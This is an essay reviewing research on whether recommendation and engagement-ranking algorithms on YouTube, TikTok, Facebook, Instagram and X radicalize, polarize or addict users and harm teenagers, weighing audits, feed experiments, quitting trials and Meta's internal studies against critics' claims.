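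TikTok gives its users less control than YouTube does, since its algorithm selects each video in the main feed. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 automated accounts during the presidential campaign. Partisan accounts watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos on their first day, and all the accounts then watched whatever TikTok played for six days. Republican accounts got about 11.5% more material favoring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more material from the other side, mostly attacks on Democrats.

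That is a partisan skew, and the researchers could not tell whether TikTok's rules or the supply of videos caused it. It is not a rabbit hole, because the share of political videos jumped after the first day and then fell as the accounts kept watching, although it stayed above the level for neutral accounts. Recommendations became more one-sided as the election approached, but the researchers created new accounts every week, so TikTok was not leading the same users to increasingly one-sided videos.

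### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Period | Viewers | Did YouTube recommend extreme videos? | Did viewers move toward them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, browsing records | 2016–2019 | 309,813 real people | Not recorded | No drift within sessions |
| Faddoul and colleagues | October 2018 to February 2020 | Automated, no history | Yes for conspiracy videos, then fewer | Not tested |
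| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Recommendations from mid-2019, comments from earlier years | Automated, no history; real commenters | Rarely, and mostly through channel recommendations | Yes, cause unknown |
| Chen and colleagues | Late 2020 | 1,181 real people | Mostly to people already watching them | Rarely |
| Haroon and colleagues | 2022 or earlier | 100,000 automated, trained | A small but growing share | Not tested |
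| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, bots | Early 2023 | Automated, with real histories | Less partisan ones than heavy viewers chose | Not on average |

Many of the disagreements disappear if we ask separately whether YouTube's recommendations can lead viewers to problematic content and how many viewers follow them there. *Systematic review*, a survey of the research, concludes that the recommender system "can facilitate pathways to problematic content". That is compatible with the finding that few people take those pathways.

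The type of account matters too. Haroon's team used sock puppets that were not logged in and concluded that YouTube leaned right. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reports the reverse, based on 360 bots that each had a new Google account. Hosseinmardi's team noticed in their own tests that YouTube treats logged-in and logged-out visitors differently. The researchers also judged politics differently, some by channel and others by individual video. Results that depend this much on the setup are weak evidence of which side YouTube favors.

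An average effect can also hide harm to a small group. If recommendations nudge 99 viewers toward the center and lead one to a white-nationalist channel, the average effect is moderating, but the hundredth viewer may be the one who matters. The bot experiment deliberately included many heavy far-right viewers to address this, but they were already on the far right when it began. The critics were more worried about moderate viewers who were about to be drawn in, and nobody knows how to identify them in advance. The average results contradict Harris's image of an entire ant colony tilting, but a narrower claim about a few susceptible people might still be true.

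### YouTube before 2019

Defenders of the critics can reply that most of this research came after YouTube had changed its recommendations. YouTube announced on January 25, 2019 that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, such as those promoting miracle cures or a flat Earth. In June it said that viewing of such videos from recommendations had fallen by half, and in December it raised the figure to 70%. If the critics' warnings led the company to fix the problem, an audit from 2020 that finds little wrong is evidence that the critics succeeded.

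The reply is sound but incomplete. YouTube acted under pressure from legislators and the public, which the critics had helped to create. Hosseinmardi's team say their bot findings apply only after 2019, because testing the earlier system would mean rebuilding it. Chen's team add that susceptible people may already have become radicalized by 2020, so some of the subscriptions they recorded could be left over from the old recommendations. But Harris was still using the present tense when he testified five months after the announcement, though he acknowledged that YouTube had demoted flat-Earth videos.

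Some evidence predates the change, and it best supports the critics' claims about what YouTube recommended. From October 2018, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid collected daily recommendations from more than 1,000 news and information channels and trained software to recognize conspiracy videos. At the peak in late 2018, almost 10% of the recommendations were for such videos, or 6% when the researchers gave more weight to popular starting videos. Much of this content concerned aliens, faked Moon landings, the end of the world or QAnon. The unweighted share fell to 3% by early June 2019. The weighted share later rose again, and at the end of the study it was only 40% below its level when YouTube announced the change.

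Chaslot was one of the critics, but he and his co-authors also reported the improvement. Their figures are for visitors with no viewing history, and someone who often watched conspiracy videos would probably have been recommended more of them. A 6% share of conspiracy theories in the recommendations beside popular news videos is still a serious problem, and Harris was right to say so.

The evidence that recommendations moved people to the far right is much weaker. Three of the four years in Hosseinmardi's browsing records came before YouTube's announcement, and they show no drift toward the far right within sessions. The far-right audience was about 0.05% of users and shrank slightly after a peak in late 2016, but it should have grown if recommendations were drawing people in. Its members did watch more, however. Far-right channels' share of viewing time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in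 2019, and that of anti-woke channels rose from 0.31% to 1.02%.

These records exclude viewing on phones, and about a fifth of the videos had become unavailable, so the researchers had to use software to estimate those videos' politics. The records also measure far-right viewing, not belief in the conspiracy theories that the 2018 recommendations mostly promoted. No comparable study tracked what happened to people who clicked on those recommendations.

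## Whether engagement ranking polarized users and spread falsehood

Several research teams have run randomized experiments on the feeds of thousands of volunteers on Facebook, Instagram and X, so the evidence on polarization is better than the evidence on extremism. Their results look contradictory until one separates four questions: whether engagement ranking favors divisive posts, whether seeing such posts makes people more hostile to the other party, whether the ranking changes people's views on policy, and whether it caused the rise in hostility across a whole country. Political scientists call dislike of the opposing side affective polarization, and it can grow even when disagreement about issues such as taxes or immigration does not. The evidence is strong that ranking favors divisive posts, weaker that it changes people's hostility or policy views, and weakest that it caused a country-wide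 rise in hostility.

### Which posts the ranking favors

Twitter was convenient to study because it offered both a ranked feed and a chronological one. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 American users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the ranked feed would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

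The ranked tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores vary), and more partisan and more hostile to political opponents by 0.24 SD each. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 SD, which is large for research of this kind. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt somewhat worse about the other side and slightly better about their own.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They preferred the ranked tweets very slightly overall, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. Ranking therefore increased the time people spent on the site while showing them political tweets they liked less, which is what the critics mean by a bad proxy objective. These findings are the best evidence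 for Harris's complaint that platforms discriminate against civility.

Ranking posts by what users say they want, the obvious remedy, may make feeds calmer but strengthen filter bubbles. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets this way, anger and partisanship fell, but almost entirely because the new ranking showed fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The ranking chose from only about 20 tweets, so the result may not hold for a larger pool.

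A later experiment on X, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Ranking may therefore spread hostility partly by promoting political posts in general, without favoring the most hostile ones.

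### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on the largest experiments, during the 2020 American election. Meta's staff helped run them, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their political attitudes and their feelings about the other party did not detectably change. Another experiment in the same project removed reshared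 posts from people's feeds and also found no detectable change in attitudes. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Andy Guess about these studies, concludes that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization".

The project also measured filter bubbles, the danger Harris had illustrated with two neighbors who disagreed about masks. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) found that the median American user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those on the other side. Only 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, though that is still nearly 50 million of the 231 million Americans who use Facebook every month. Political posts made up only about 7% of what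 the median user saw, so most of the material from like-minded sources was not about politics.

For three months, Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded material from 53.7% to 36.2% of the feed for a randomly chosen part of a group of 23,377 users. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight main outcomes, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims, and the study was large enough to rule out effects above 0.12 standard deviations. Users whose feeds were changed were more likely to react to, comment on or share the like-minded posts they still saw.

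In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues challenged the chronological-feed study in a comment in *Science*. Meta had introduced temporary emergency measures around the 2020 election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The comment showed that these measures had reduced misinformation in the ordinary ranked feed while the study was running. Readers might therefore have wrongly concluded that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from untrustworthy news better than a chronological feed does. Guess's team stood by the study but accepted that a different version of the algorithm might have produced different results.

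The criticism is fair. It matters most for the finding about untrustworthy sources, but it also narrows the finding about attitudes. If the ranked feed contained unusually little untrustworthy content that autumn, leaving it reduced people's exposure to such content less than it would have in an ordinary month.

### Two experiments on X

Researchers had to study X without its owner's help. Piccardi and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reordered people's feeds as they loaded. They used a language model to score each political post on eight attitudes that threaten democracy, such as hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and these made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the experiment.

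The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants, and the researchers left the feeds alone for the first three. For the next week, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, which cut the number they saw by 91%, and added hostile posts to others' feeds, which raised the number by 23%. Participants rated their feelings toward the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise, and the effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could be anything from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

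The researchers equate these shifts with three years or more of the long-term rise in American hostility. That comparison makes the result sound bigger than it is, because they took the last measurement the day after the experiment ended and nobody knows whether the effect lasted. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but the survey afterward showed no change in either.

People in the study who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, against 4.96% in the comparison group, and reshared 0.46%, against 0.74%. These differences were not statistically significant and could be due to chance in a study of this size. If they were real, likes per post fell by about a sixth and reshares by more than a third, which a company that ranks by engagement would certainly notice. The study therefore doesn't prove, as is sometimes claimed, that a platform could remove hostility without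 losing engagement.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the other experiment, which tested X's own algorithm. The researchers paid American users in the summer of 2023 to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Because 24% had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the researchers could observe the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

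Switching it on moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to put first the issues that Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

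The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on a combined scale of political attitudes and came mostly from Republicans and independents. Affective polarization and party loyalty did not change, and switching the algorithm off did not change any political attitude.

The posts people saw help explain this. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organizations, 27% more from political activists and 20% more conservative posts. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw much of the same material.

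The algorithm slightly weakened Democrats' filter bubble, raising conservative posts from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political posts they saw, so this is not the kind of bubble Harris described. It did favor activists from each user's own side, but it did not make people hate the other party more. A shift of about five points is far from mind control, but it does show that a ranked feed can change political opinions within weeks, which Doctorow and others who dismiss the "mind-control ray" have to accept.

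### How the results fit together

| Experiment | People | What changed | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Over 20,000 on each platform | Ranked feed replaced by a chronological one | Three months | No detectable change in attitudes or hostility |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | Like-minded sources cut by a third | Three months | No detectable change in attitudes or hostility |
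| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | Hostile posts cut by 91% or raised by 23% | One week, after three days without changes | About 2 degrees warmer or colder toward the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | About 1,200 | Chronological feed replaced by X's ranked one | Seven weeks | Views moved right, no change in hostility |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | About 3,760 | X's ranked feed replaced by a chronological one | Seven weeks | No detectable change |

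Much of the disagreement between the experiments comes from how much hostile material each removed. Cutting like-minded sources on Facebook reduced uncivil posts from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed, about a third of a percentage point, while the experiment on X removed nearly 10 points of hostile material. If hostility rises in proportion to exposure, the X results imply that the Facebook change should have warmed people's feelings by roughly 0.07 to 0.35 degrees, which is probably too little to detect even with 23,377 people. The two teams defined hostile material differently, so these figures are only a guide, but they show that one study can find an effect and the other none without either being wrong.

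Adding something to a feed may also have a larger effect than removing it. On X, a 23% increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect as a 91% cut, and turning the algorithm on changed opinions, while turning it off did not. Nyhan and colleagues, who for ethical reasons only reduced like-minded material, had warned that increasing it might do more harm than reducing it did good. If so, the null results from 2020 show that changing the feed does little to repair harm, but they are weaker evidence about whether the feed caused harm in the first place.

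Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge one weakness in this explanation. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but people who seek out that setting may still differ in ways that surveys don't capture, such as a desire for control, and may react differently to the same posts.

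The platforms differ too. X attracts people who want politics, and its algorithm favored one side. Politics is a small share of the feed on Facebook, so the algorithm there has less political content to rank.

In the 2025 study of short-term exposure to filter bubbles, Naijia Liu, Brandon Stewart and their colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube, using real videos, and gave some viewers balanced recommendations and others slanted ones. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they found no consistent effect on policy views. They argue that the burden of proof has moved to those who say algorithms polarize people. That seems right for short viewing sessions. But people on X had weeks to find new accounts to follow, and viewers in a short session on an artificial site can't do that.

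### Whether false news spreads six times faster

Harris listed this figure as an example of "algorithmic extremism". It comes from a 2018 study in *Science* by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral of MIT. They traced about 126,000 cascades, chains of retweets that start from one tweet, for stories that fact-checkers had judged true or false. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Harris therefore reported a real result, but he stated it more broadly than the study supports.

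Fact-checkers choose doubtful stories that are already circulating, so a sample of fact-checked stories leaves out most ordinary news. Most false stories also reached few people. The top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000, so a comparison of how quickly true and false stories reached 1,500 people covers only exceptional cases.

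The larger problem is that the figure is very weak evidence about ranking. The tweets date from 2006 to 2017, and Twitter introduced its ranked feed only in 2016, so for most of that period people were retweeting from a chronological feed. The MIT team found that automated accounts spread true and false stories about equally, and suggested that people preferred the false ones because they were more novel. Harris himself added the explanation that fake news is "free to evolve to confirm existing beliefs".

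*Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022), which builds on the MIT work, describes false cascades as wider and deeper than true ones. In a 2021 reanalysis, Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander showed that nearly all such differences in shape disappear when comparing true and false cascades of the same size. False stories spread in much the same way as true ones but are more infectious, and a small difference in infectiousness can greatly change the total number of shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each share of a true story leads to 0.8 further shares on average, and each share of a false story to 0.9. The true story ends up with an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 shares in total, and the false one with 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.

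Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and three colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Nature* in 2024 and concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that a small group who go looking for it see most of it. Average exposure was also low on Facebook, where sources that repeatedly posted misinformation supplied 0.76% of what people saw in the comparison group of Nyhan and colleagues' study, or about two of 267 posts a day. Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources during the 2016 election.

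Budak's team still want the platforms held responsible for what reaches that small group, where the risk of violence or refused medical treatment is highest. Harris's testimony described a public that was losing touch with reality as a whole, and these numbers do not support that.

### Whether a word of outrage adds 17%

Harris's figure of 17% more retweets for each word of moral outrage comes from *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017). Brady, Wills and colleagues analyzed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, counting words that appear in both a list of moral words and a list of emotional ones, such as "hate". Each additional such word was associated with 20% more retweets on average, so Harris's figure appears to understate the result.

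But the 17% figure covers only tweets about same-sex marriage, where each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. Many of these tweets were celebrating, with hashtags such as #lovewins. "Moral outrage" is therefore the wrong description of the number he quoted. It would better describe the climate change tweets, where negative words were associated with 31% more retweets and positive ones made no clear difference.

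The general finding has held up, but the effect is smaller than first reported. Milli and colleagues described the results of early replication attempts as mixed. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, then found an effect of 15% in a large new test and 12% across all the available studies. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* reports an effect of 10% to 17% for news outlets on Facebook and Twitter.

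All of these studies measure what people choose to share. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* gives the usual explanation: people share such posts to show which group they belong to, the words attract attention, and the platform's design amplifies both. The figure is consistent with Harris's account of engagement ranking, but only a comparison of ranked and unranked feeds, like the one on Twitter in 2023, can show what the ranking adds.

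### What short experiments cannot reach

Harris's largest claim, about the loss of a shared reality, covered ten years, much longer than a three-month experiment. If a feed made people colder toward the other party by a tenth of a degree a month, the change after three months would be 0.3 degrees, probably too small to detect, but after ten years it would be 12 degrees. Nyhan and colleagues accept that they could not capture effects that build up over years. They checked whether people who had joined Facebook earlier responded differently and found no sign of it, which is weak evidence against a slow build-up.

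Trials also miss harms that reach the comparison group, such as those caused by ranking's effect on what people post. A politician who learns that attacks spread further will make more of them, and journalists will report them to everyone, whatever feed they use. European political parties told Facebook that its 2018 ranking change had pushed them toward negative messages. This suggests the effect is real but doesn't show how large it is. Milli and colleagues point out that the effect would also distort their own comparison, because the chronological feed contains posts by people who have already learned what the ranking promotes.

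Experiments that take people off a platform come a little closer to testing Harris's claim, because they cut off the accounts people follow as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. In a similar experiment in 2020, leaving seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Neither experiment could remove the effect of social media on everyone else.

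The remaining evidence on whole countries comes from comparisons over time, and it doesn't support the critics. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured affective polarization in 12 rich democracies over four decades. It rose fastest in the United States, where the increase began long before news feeds existed. It rose more slowly in five other countries and fell in six, although people in all of them took up social media. In an earlier study, the same economists found that polarization in America had grown most among older people, who used the internet least.

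Such comparisons can't rule out that feeds contributed to polarization. Politicians and journalists may have picked up a style of politics on Twitter that older Americans then absorbed from cable television. Ranking may also do more damage in a country with two parties and partisan news channels than in one with several parties and a strong public broadcaster. But a cause common to all 12 countries can't by itself explain why hostility fell in half of them.

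## Whether social media design addicted users and harmed teenagers

Researchers can test Harris's claims about addiction, depression and distraction more directly than his claims about polarization, because those three happen to individuals, while polarization is partly a property of a whole country. They can pay people to stop using an app, switch off a single feature, or compare students who got Facebook early with those who got it late. The results support him most on addiction, less on teenage depression and least on attention spans.

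### Habit, self-control and addiction

Someone who opens Instagram on every bus ride without thinking about it has a habit. If they keep planning to read instead but open Instagram anyway, they have a self-control problem. Clinical addiction is more serious and typically involves cravings, withdrawal symptoms and continued use despite harm. The DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, includes gambling as a behavioral addiction but does not list social media use.

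Economists use "addiction" more loosely. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) defines it as habit formation combined with a self-control problem: using a product today makes people use it more later, and they don't keep to their own plans to use it less. By this definition, people can be somewhat addicted without being ill.

They measured both parts in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, first reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022). To test for habit, they paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. To test for self-control, the economists offered an optional tool for setting daily limits that took effect the next day. People who always kept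 to their plans would have no reason to use it, but 89% did, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks.

The economists then used a model to estimate that people would spend 31% less time on social media, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. The estimated reduction was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits, which probably made the tool more effective. Design alone can't be blamed for the 31%, because people have similar trouble with exercise and saving for retirement.

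Far fewer people meet a clinical standard. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American adults who use Instagram, and 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction, according to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025). Other measures give very different rates:

| What researchers counted | Who | Share |
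|---|---|---|
| Symptoms that suggest a risk of addiction | 380 American Instagram users | 2% |
| Compulsive use that affects sleep, work, parenting or relationships | Facebook users, by the company's own estimate | 12.5% |
| At least some agreement with "I am addicted" | The same 380 Instagram users | 18% |
| A score of 24 or more on a common addiction questionnaire | 720 Indian students aged 18 to 25 | 18.3% |
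| At least one of the more severe signs, often or always | Adults in the 2020 experiment, about their phones | 41% |

The Indian figure comes from *A cross-sectional study on social media addiction*. Differences in age and country may explain some of the variation between estimates, but much of it comes from researchers using different cutoffs for addiction.

Anderson and Wood think the press encourages people to overestimate their own addiction. They found 4,383 American news articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and only 50 that mentioned "social media habit". When they prompted another group of users to think of their use as an addiction, those users felt less in control of it. The critics may therefore make the problem slightly worse by so often calling it an addiction.

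Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), would keep the word "addiction" for the few people who can't stop using social media despite serious damage to their lives. She thinks this strengthens the case against the platforms, because a claim about a small group of badly affected children is easier to defend than one about everybody.

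### Which features hold people

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested autoplay directly, whereas the 2020 experiment did not test any particular feature. It followed 76 regular viewers, half of whom turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. Turning it off cut viewing by 21 minutes a day and shortened the average session by 17 minutes. The only difference was that viewers had to press a button to start the next episode, which otherwise began after five seconds. Most had said beforehand that they felt in control of their time on Netflix. Netflix earns most of its money from subscriptions, so a company can evidently adopt a design that keeps people watching without depending on advertising.

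YouTube users seem to notice the effect more. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Liao and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 120 Americans in which autoplay and recommendations most weakened people's sense of control, while search and playlists supported it.

The evidence that notifications drive heavy phone use is weaker. *The Social Dilemma* advised viewers to turn them off. In a randomized trial with 205 people, a week without notifications did not change how often participants checked their phones or how long they used them, but it did make them more afraid of missing out.

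There is little evidence about infinite scroll, which Harris compared to a glass that refills itself. SocietyByte's *From Mindless to Mindful* (2026) calls the feature under-researched. *Can't Stop* (2026) describes a week-long study of 104 people that compared three ways of interrupting the scroll, including visual and vibrating disturbances that grew stronger over about three and a half minutes. But interrupting people while they scroll is different from giving them a feed that ends. An experiment that randomly gave some users such a feed would test Harris's claim much better, and the platforms could easily run one.

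The best experiment on teenagers made them wait six seconds before a social media app opened. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports on 269 Danes aged 13 to 17. The wait cut daily social media use by 36% over four weeks. The teenagers opened the apps 59% less often, but their average session became 40% longer. Many of their visits must have been reflexes that a short wait could stop, which fits the idea of a habit. The wait did not help them leave once an app was open, which is when infinite scroll would matter.

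### The 170% figure

Harris told the Senate Commerce Committee that depressive symptoms among teenage girls rose 170% between 2010 and 2017. He gave no source, and the figure is hard to trace. In the U.S. government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode rose by about two-thirds, from about 12% in 2010 to 20% in 2017. The psychologist Jean Twenge and her colleagues, using a different survey, found that 58% more girls reported severe depressive symptoms in 2015 than in 2010.

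Harris's figure for depression looks far too high, although the deterioration he described was real and serious. His figure is closer to the increase in self-harm. Emergency visits for self-harm nearly tripled between 2009 and 2015 among American girls aged 10 to 14, the age group he named when speaking. He may have confused self-harm with depression, but this is a guess.

### Correlations and the arrival of Facebook

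A rise in depression that coincides with the spread of smartphones does not show that one caused the other. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski looked for a link between digital technology use and well-being in data on more than 350,000 American and British adolescents. Technology use explained 0.4% of the variation in well-being, about as much as eating potatoes, according to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*.

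In response, *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) argues that studies like this one mix social media with other technology, girls with boys, and depression with broader measures of well-being. Haidt and Rausch prefer a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, in which those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than one hour.

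Heavy social media users can have twice the risk of depression even when heavy use explains only a tiny percentage of the variation in who is depressed. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 teenagers are heavy users, and 20% of them are depressed, compared with 10% of the other 800. Heavy use explains only about 1.5% of the variation, because most heavy users are not depressed and most depressed teenagers are not heavy users. If heavy use caused the whole difference, it would account for 20 of the 120 cases. It would be far from the main cause of depression, but parents would not consider it as trivial as eating potatoes.

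Neither study shows whether heavy use or poor mental health came first. Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch cite studies that followed the same adolescents over time, including one of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, in which heavy use predicted later symptoms. But in 2026 Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at Manchester, who followed about 25,000 English pupils over three school years, found that heavier use did not predict later anxiety or depression.

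Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges offers a way around this problem. It opened to them in stages between 2004 and 2006, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that did not. In a 2022 paper, they found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Students' moods could hardly have determined when Facebook reached their campus, so this is good evidence that Facebook caused the decline.

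The study is weaker evidence against the designs that Harris criticized. Facebook had no news feed until September 2006 and no like button until 2009, so engagement ranking and infinite scroll can't explain most of the harm it found. The economists thought students were comparing themselves unfavorably with others, which people can do on any site with profiles and photographs.

Haidt and Rausch also cite research from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened after fast internet arrived, especially among young people and women. Fast internet brings games, pornography and streaming as well as social media, so these studies are harder to interpret.

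### What happens when people quit

Most of the experiments ask people to leave a platform or use it less. The table gives the average improvement in standard deviations:

| Experiment or review | What participants did | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, published 2020 | Left Facebook for four weeks | 0.09 in well-being |
| Allcott and colleagues, published 2025 | Left Facebook or Instagram for five extra weeks | About 0.05 in a related index |
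| *Digital Addiction*, paid group | Cut use by 56 minutes a day for three weeks | 0.09 in well-being, no clear change in depression or anxiety |
| Christopher Ferguson's review of 27 studies | Mostly cut down or quit | 0.09, but possibly zero |
| A later review of 32 trials | Cut down or quit | 0.19 in depression, 0.28 in anxiety, 0.22 in well-being |

An improvement of 0.09 would move an average person from 50th to about 46th in a line of 100 people with the happiest at the front. Haidt and Rausch object that Ferguson combined trials lasting a day or two, in which people felt worse, with longer ones in which they felt better. The criticism is fair, since people who have just given up a habit may be irritable at first. But the 2025 experiment, with more than 35,000 users, is by far the largest and found the smallest effect. Published effects from small trials tend to be too large, because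 researchers are more likely to publish the trials that find something. Participants also know they have quit, and may report feeling better because they expect to.

Most of these people were adults. The Danish teenagers cut their use by about a third and reported no change in well-being, though a trial with 269 participants could easily miss an effect as small as 0.1.

### Meta's own research

In 2020 Meta ran an experiment of this kind, called Project Mercury, which became public only in November 2025 through a lawsuit by American school districts. Meta asked a random group of users to stop using Facebook for a week. According to Haidt and Rausch, the company's own summary reported that these users felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves less with others. Meta stopped the work and said that the "existing media narrative" had tainted the results. The objection has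 some merit, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, but Meta could have designed a better test if it wanted to know the answer. One employee reportedly compared burying the results to what the tobacco industry had done.

Other internal documents show that a senior data scientist worried that encouraging repeat visits made the products more addictive without making them much more valuable, and compared intermittent rewards to slot machines, as Harris had. An internal email gave the overall goal as "total teen time spent", which supports Harris's account of what the company was optimizing for.

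The surveys are harder to interpret. In one, about a third of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies, and 22% said it made them feel better. In another, with more than 200,000 users, 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the past week. People can report whether a stranger has propositioned them more reliably than they can judge what caused their depression.

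### Where Haidt and Odgers disagree

In *The great rewiring*, a review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, Odgers (2024) wrote that the claim that technology was causing an epidemic of mental illness "is not supported by science" and might distract from the real causes. Haidt and Rausch now ask separately whether social media is safe for adolescents and whether it caused much of the rise in mental illness after 2012. They concede that the second question is harder, but conclude that social media is unsafe for adolescents and did cause much of the rise.

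Part of the disagreement is about which harms to count. Odgers's argument about mental illness is largely about the effects of ordinary use, whereas Haidt also counts blackmail over sexual images, harassment and drug sales. Techdirt's *Jonathan Haidt's Claims On Kids & Tech Crumble Under Scrutiny* criticizes him for turning to such crimes when asked for evidence on mental health. The criticism is fair if the question is what scrolling does, but a parent deciding whether an app is safe will care about the crimes too. These crimes depend on letting strangers contact children and have little to do with engagement ranking, so a less engaging feed would not prevent them.

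They also disagree about whether trials on individuals can settle the matter. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) argues that a girl who quits for three weeks still has friends who are online, so if social media has replaced meeting in person, her quitting won't bring the meetings back. The trials also test the effect of quitting after years of use, but the question is what happens to a child who joins. Other people's use can strongly affect whether someone wants to stay on a platform. In a study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month, but would have paid to have it gone if most other students gave it up too.

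Felton is right that small effects in these trials don't refute Haidt, but they don't confirm his view either. The Facebook study suggests some caution about large group effects. Whole campuses joined within a short time, so its estimate includes some of the effects students had on one another, yet it was about the same size as in the trials of quitting. However, the effects of early Facebook on a residential campus may be a poor guide to the effects of TikTok on 12-year-olds.

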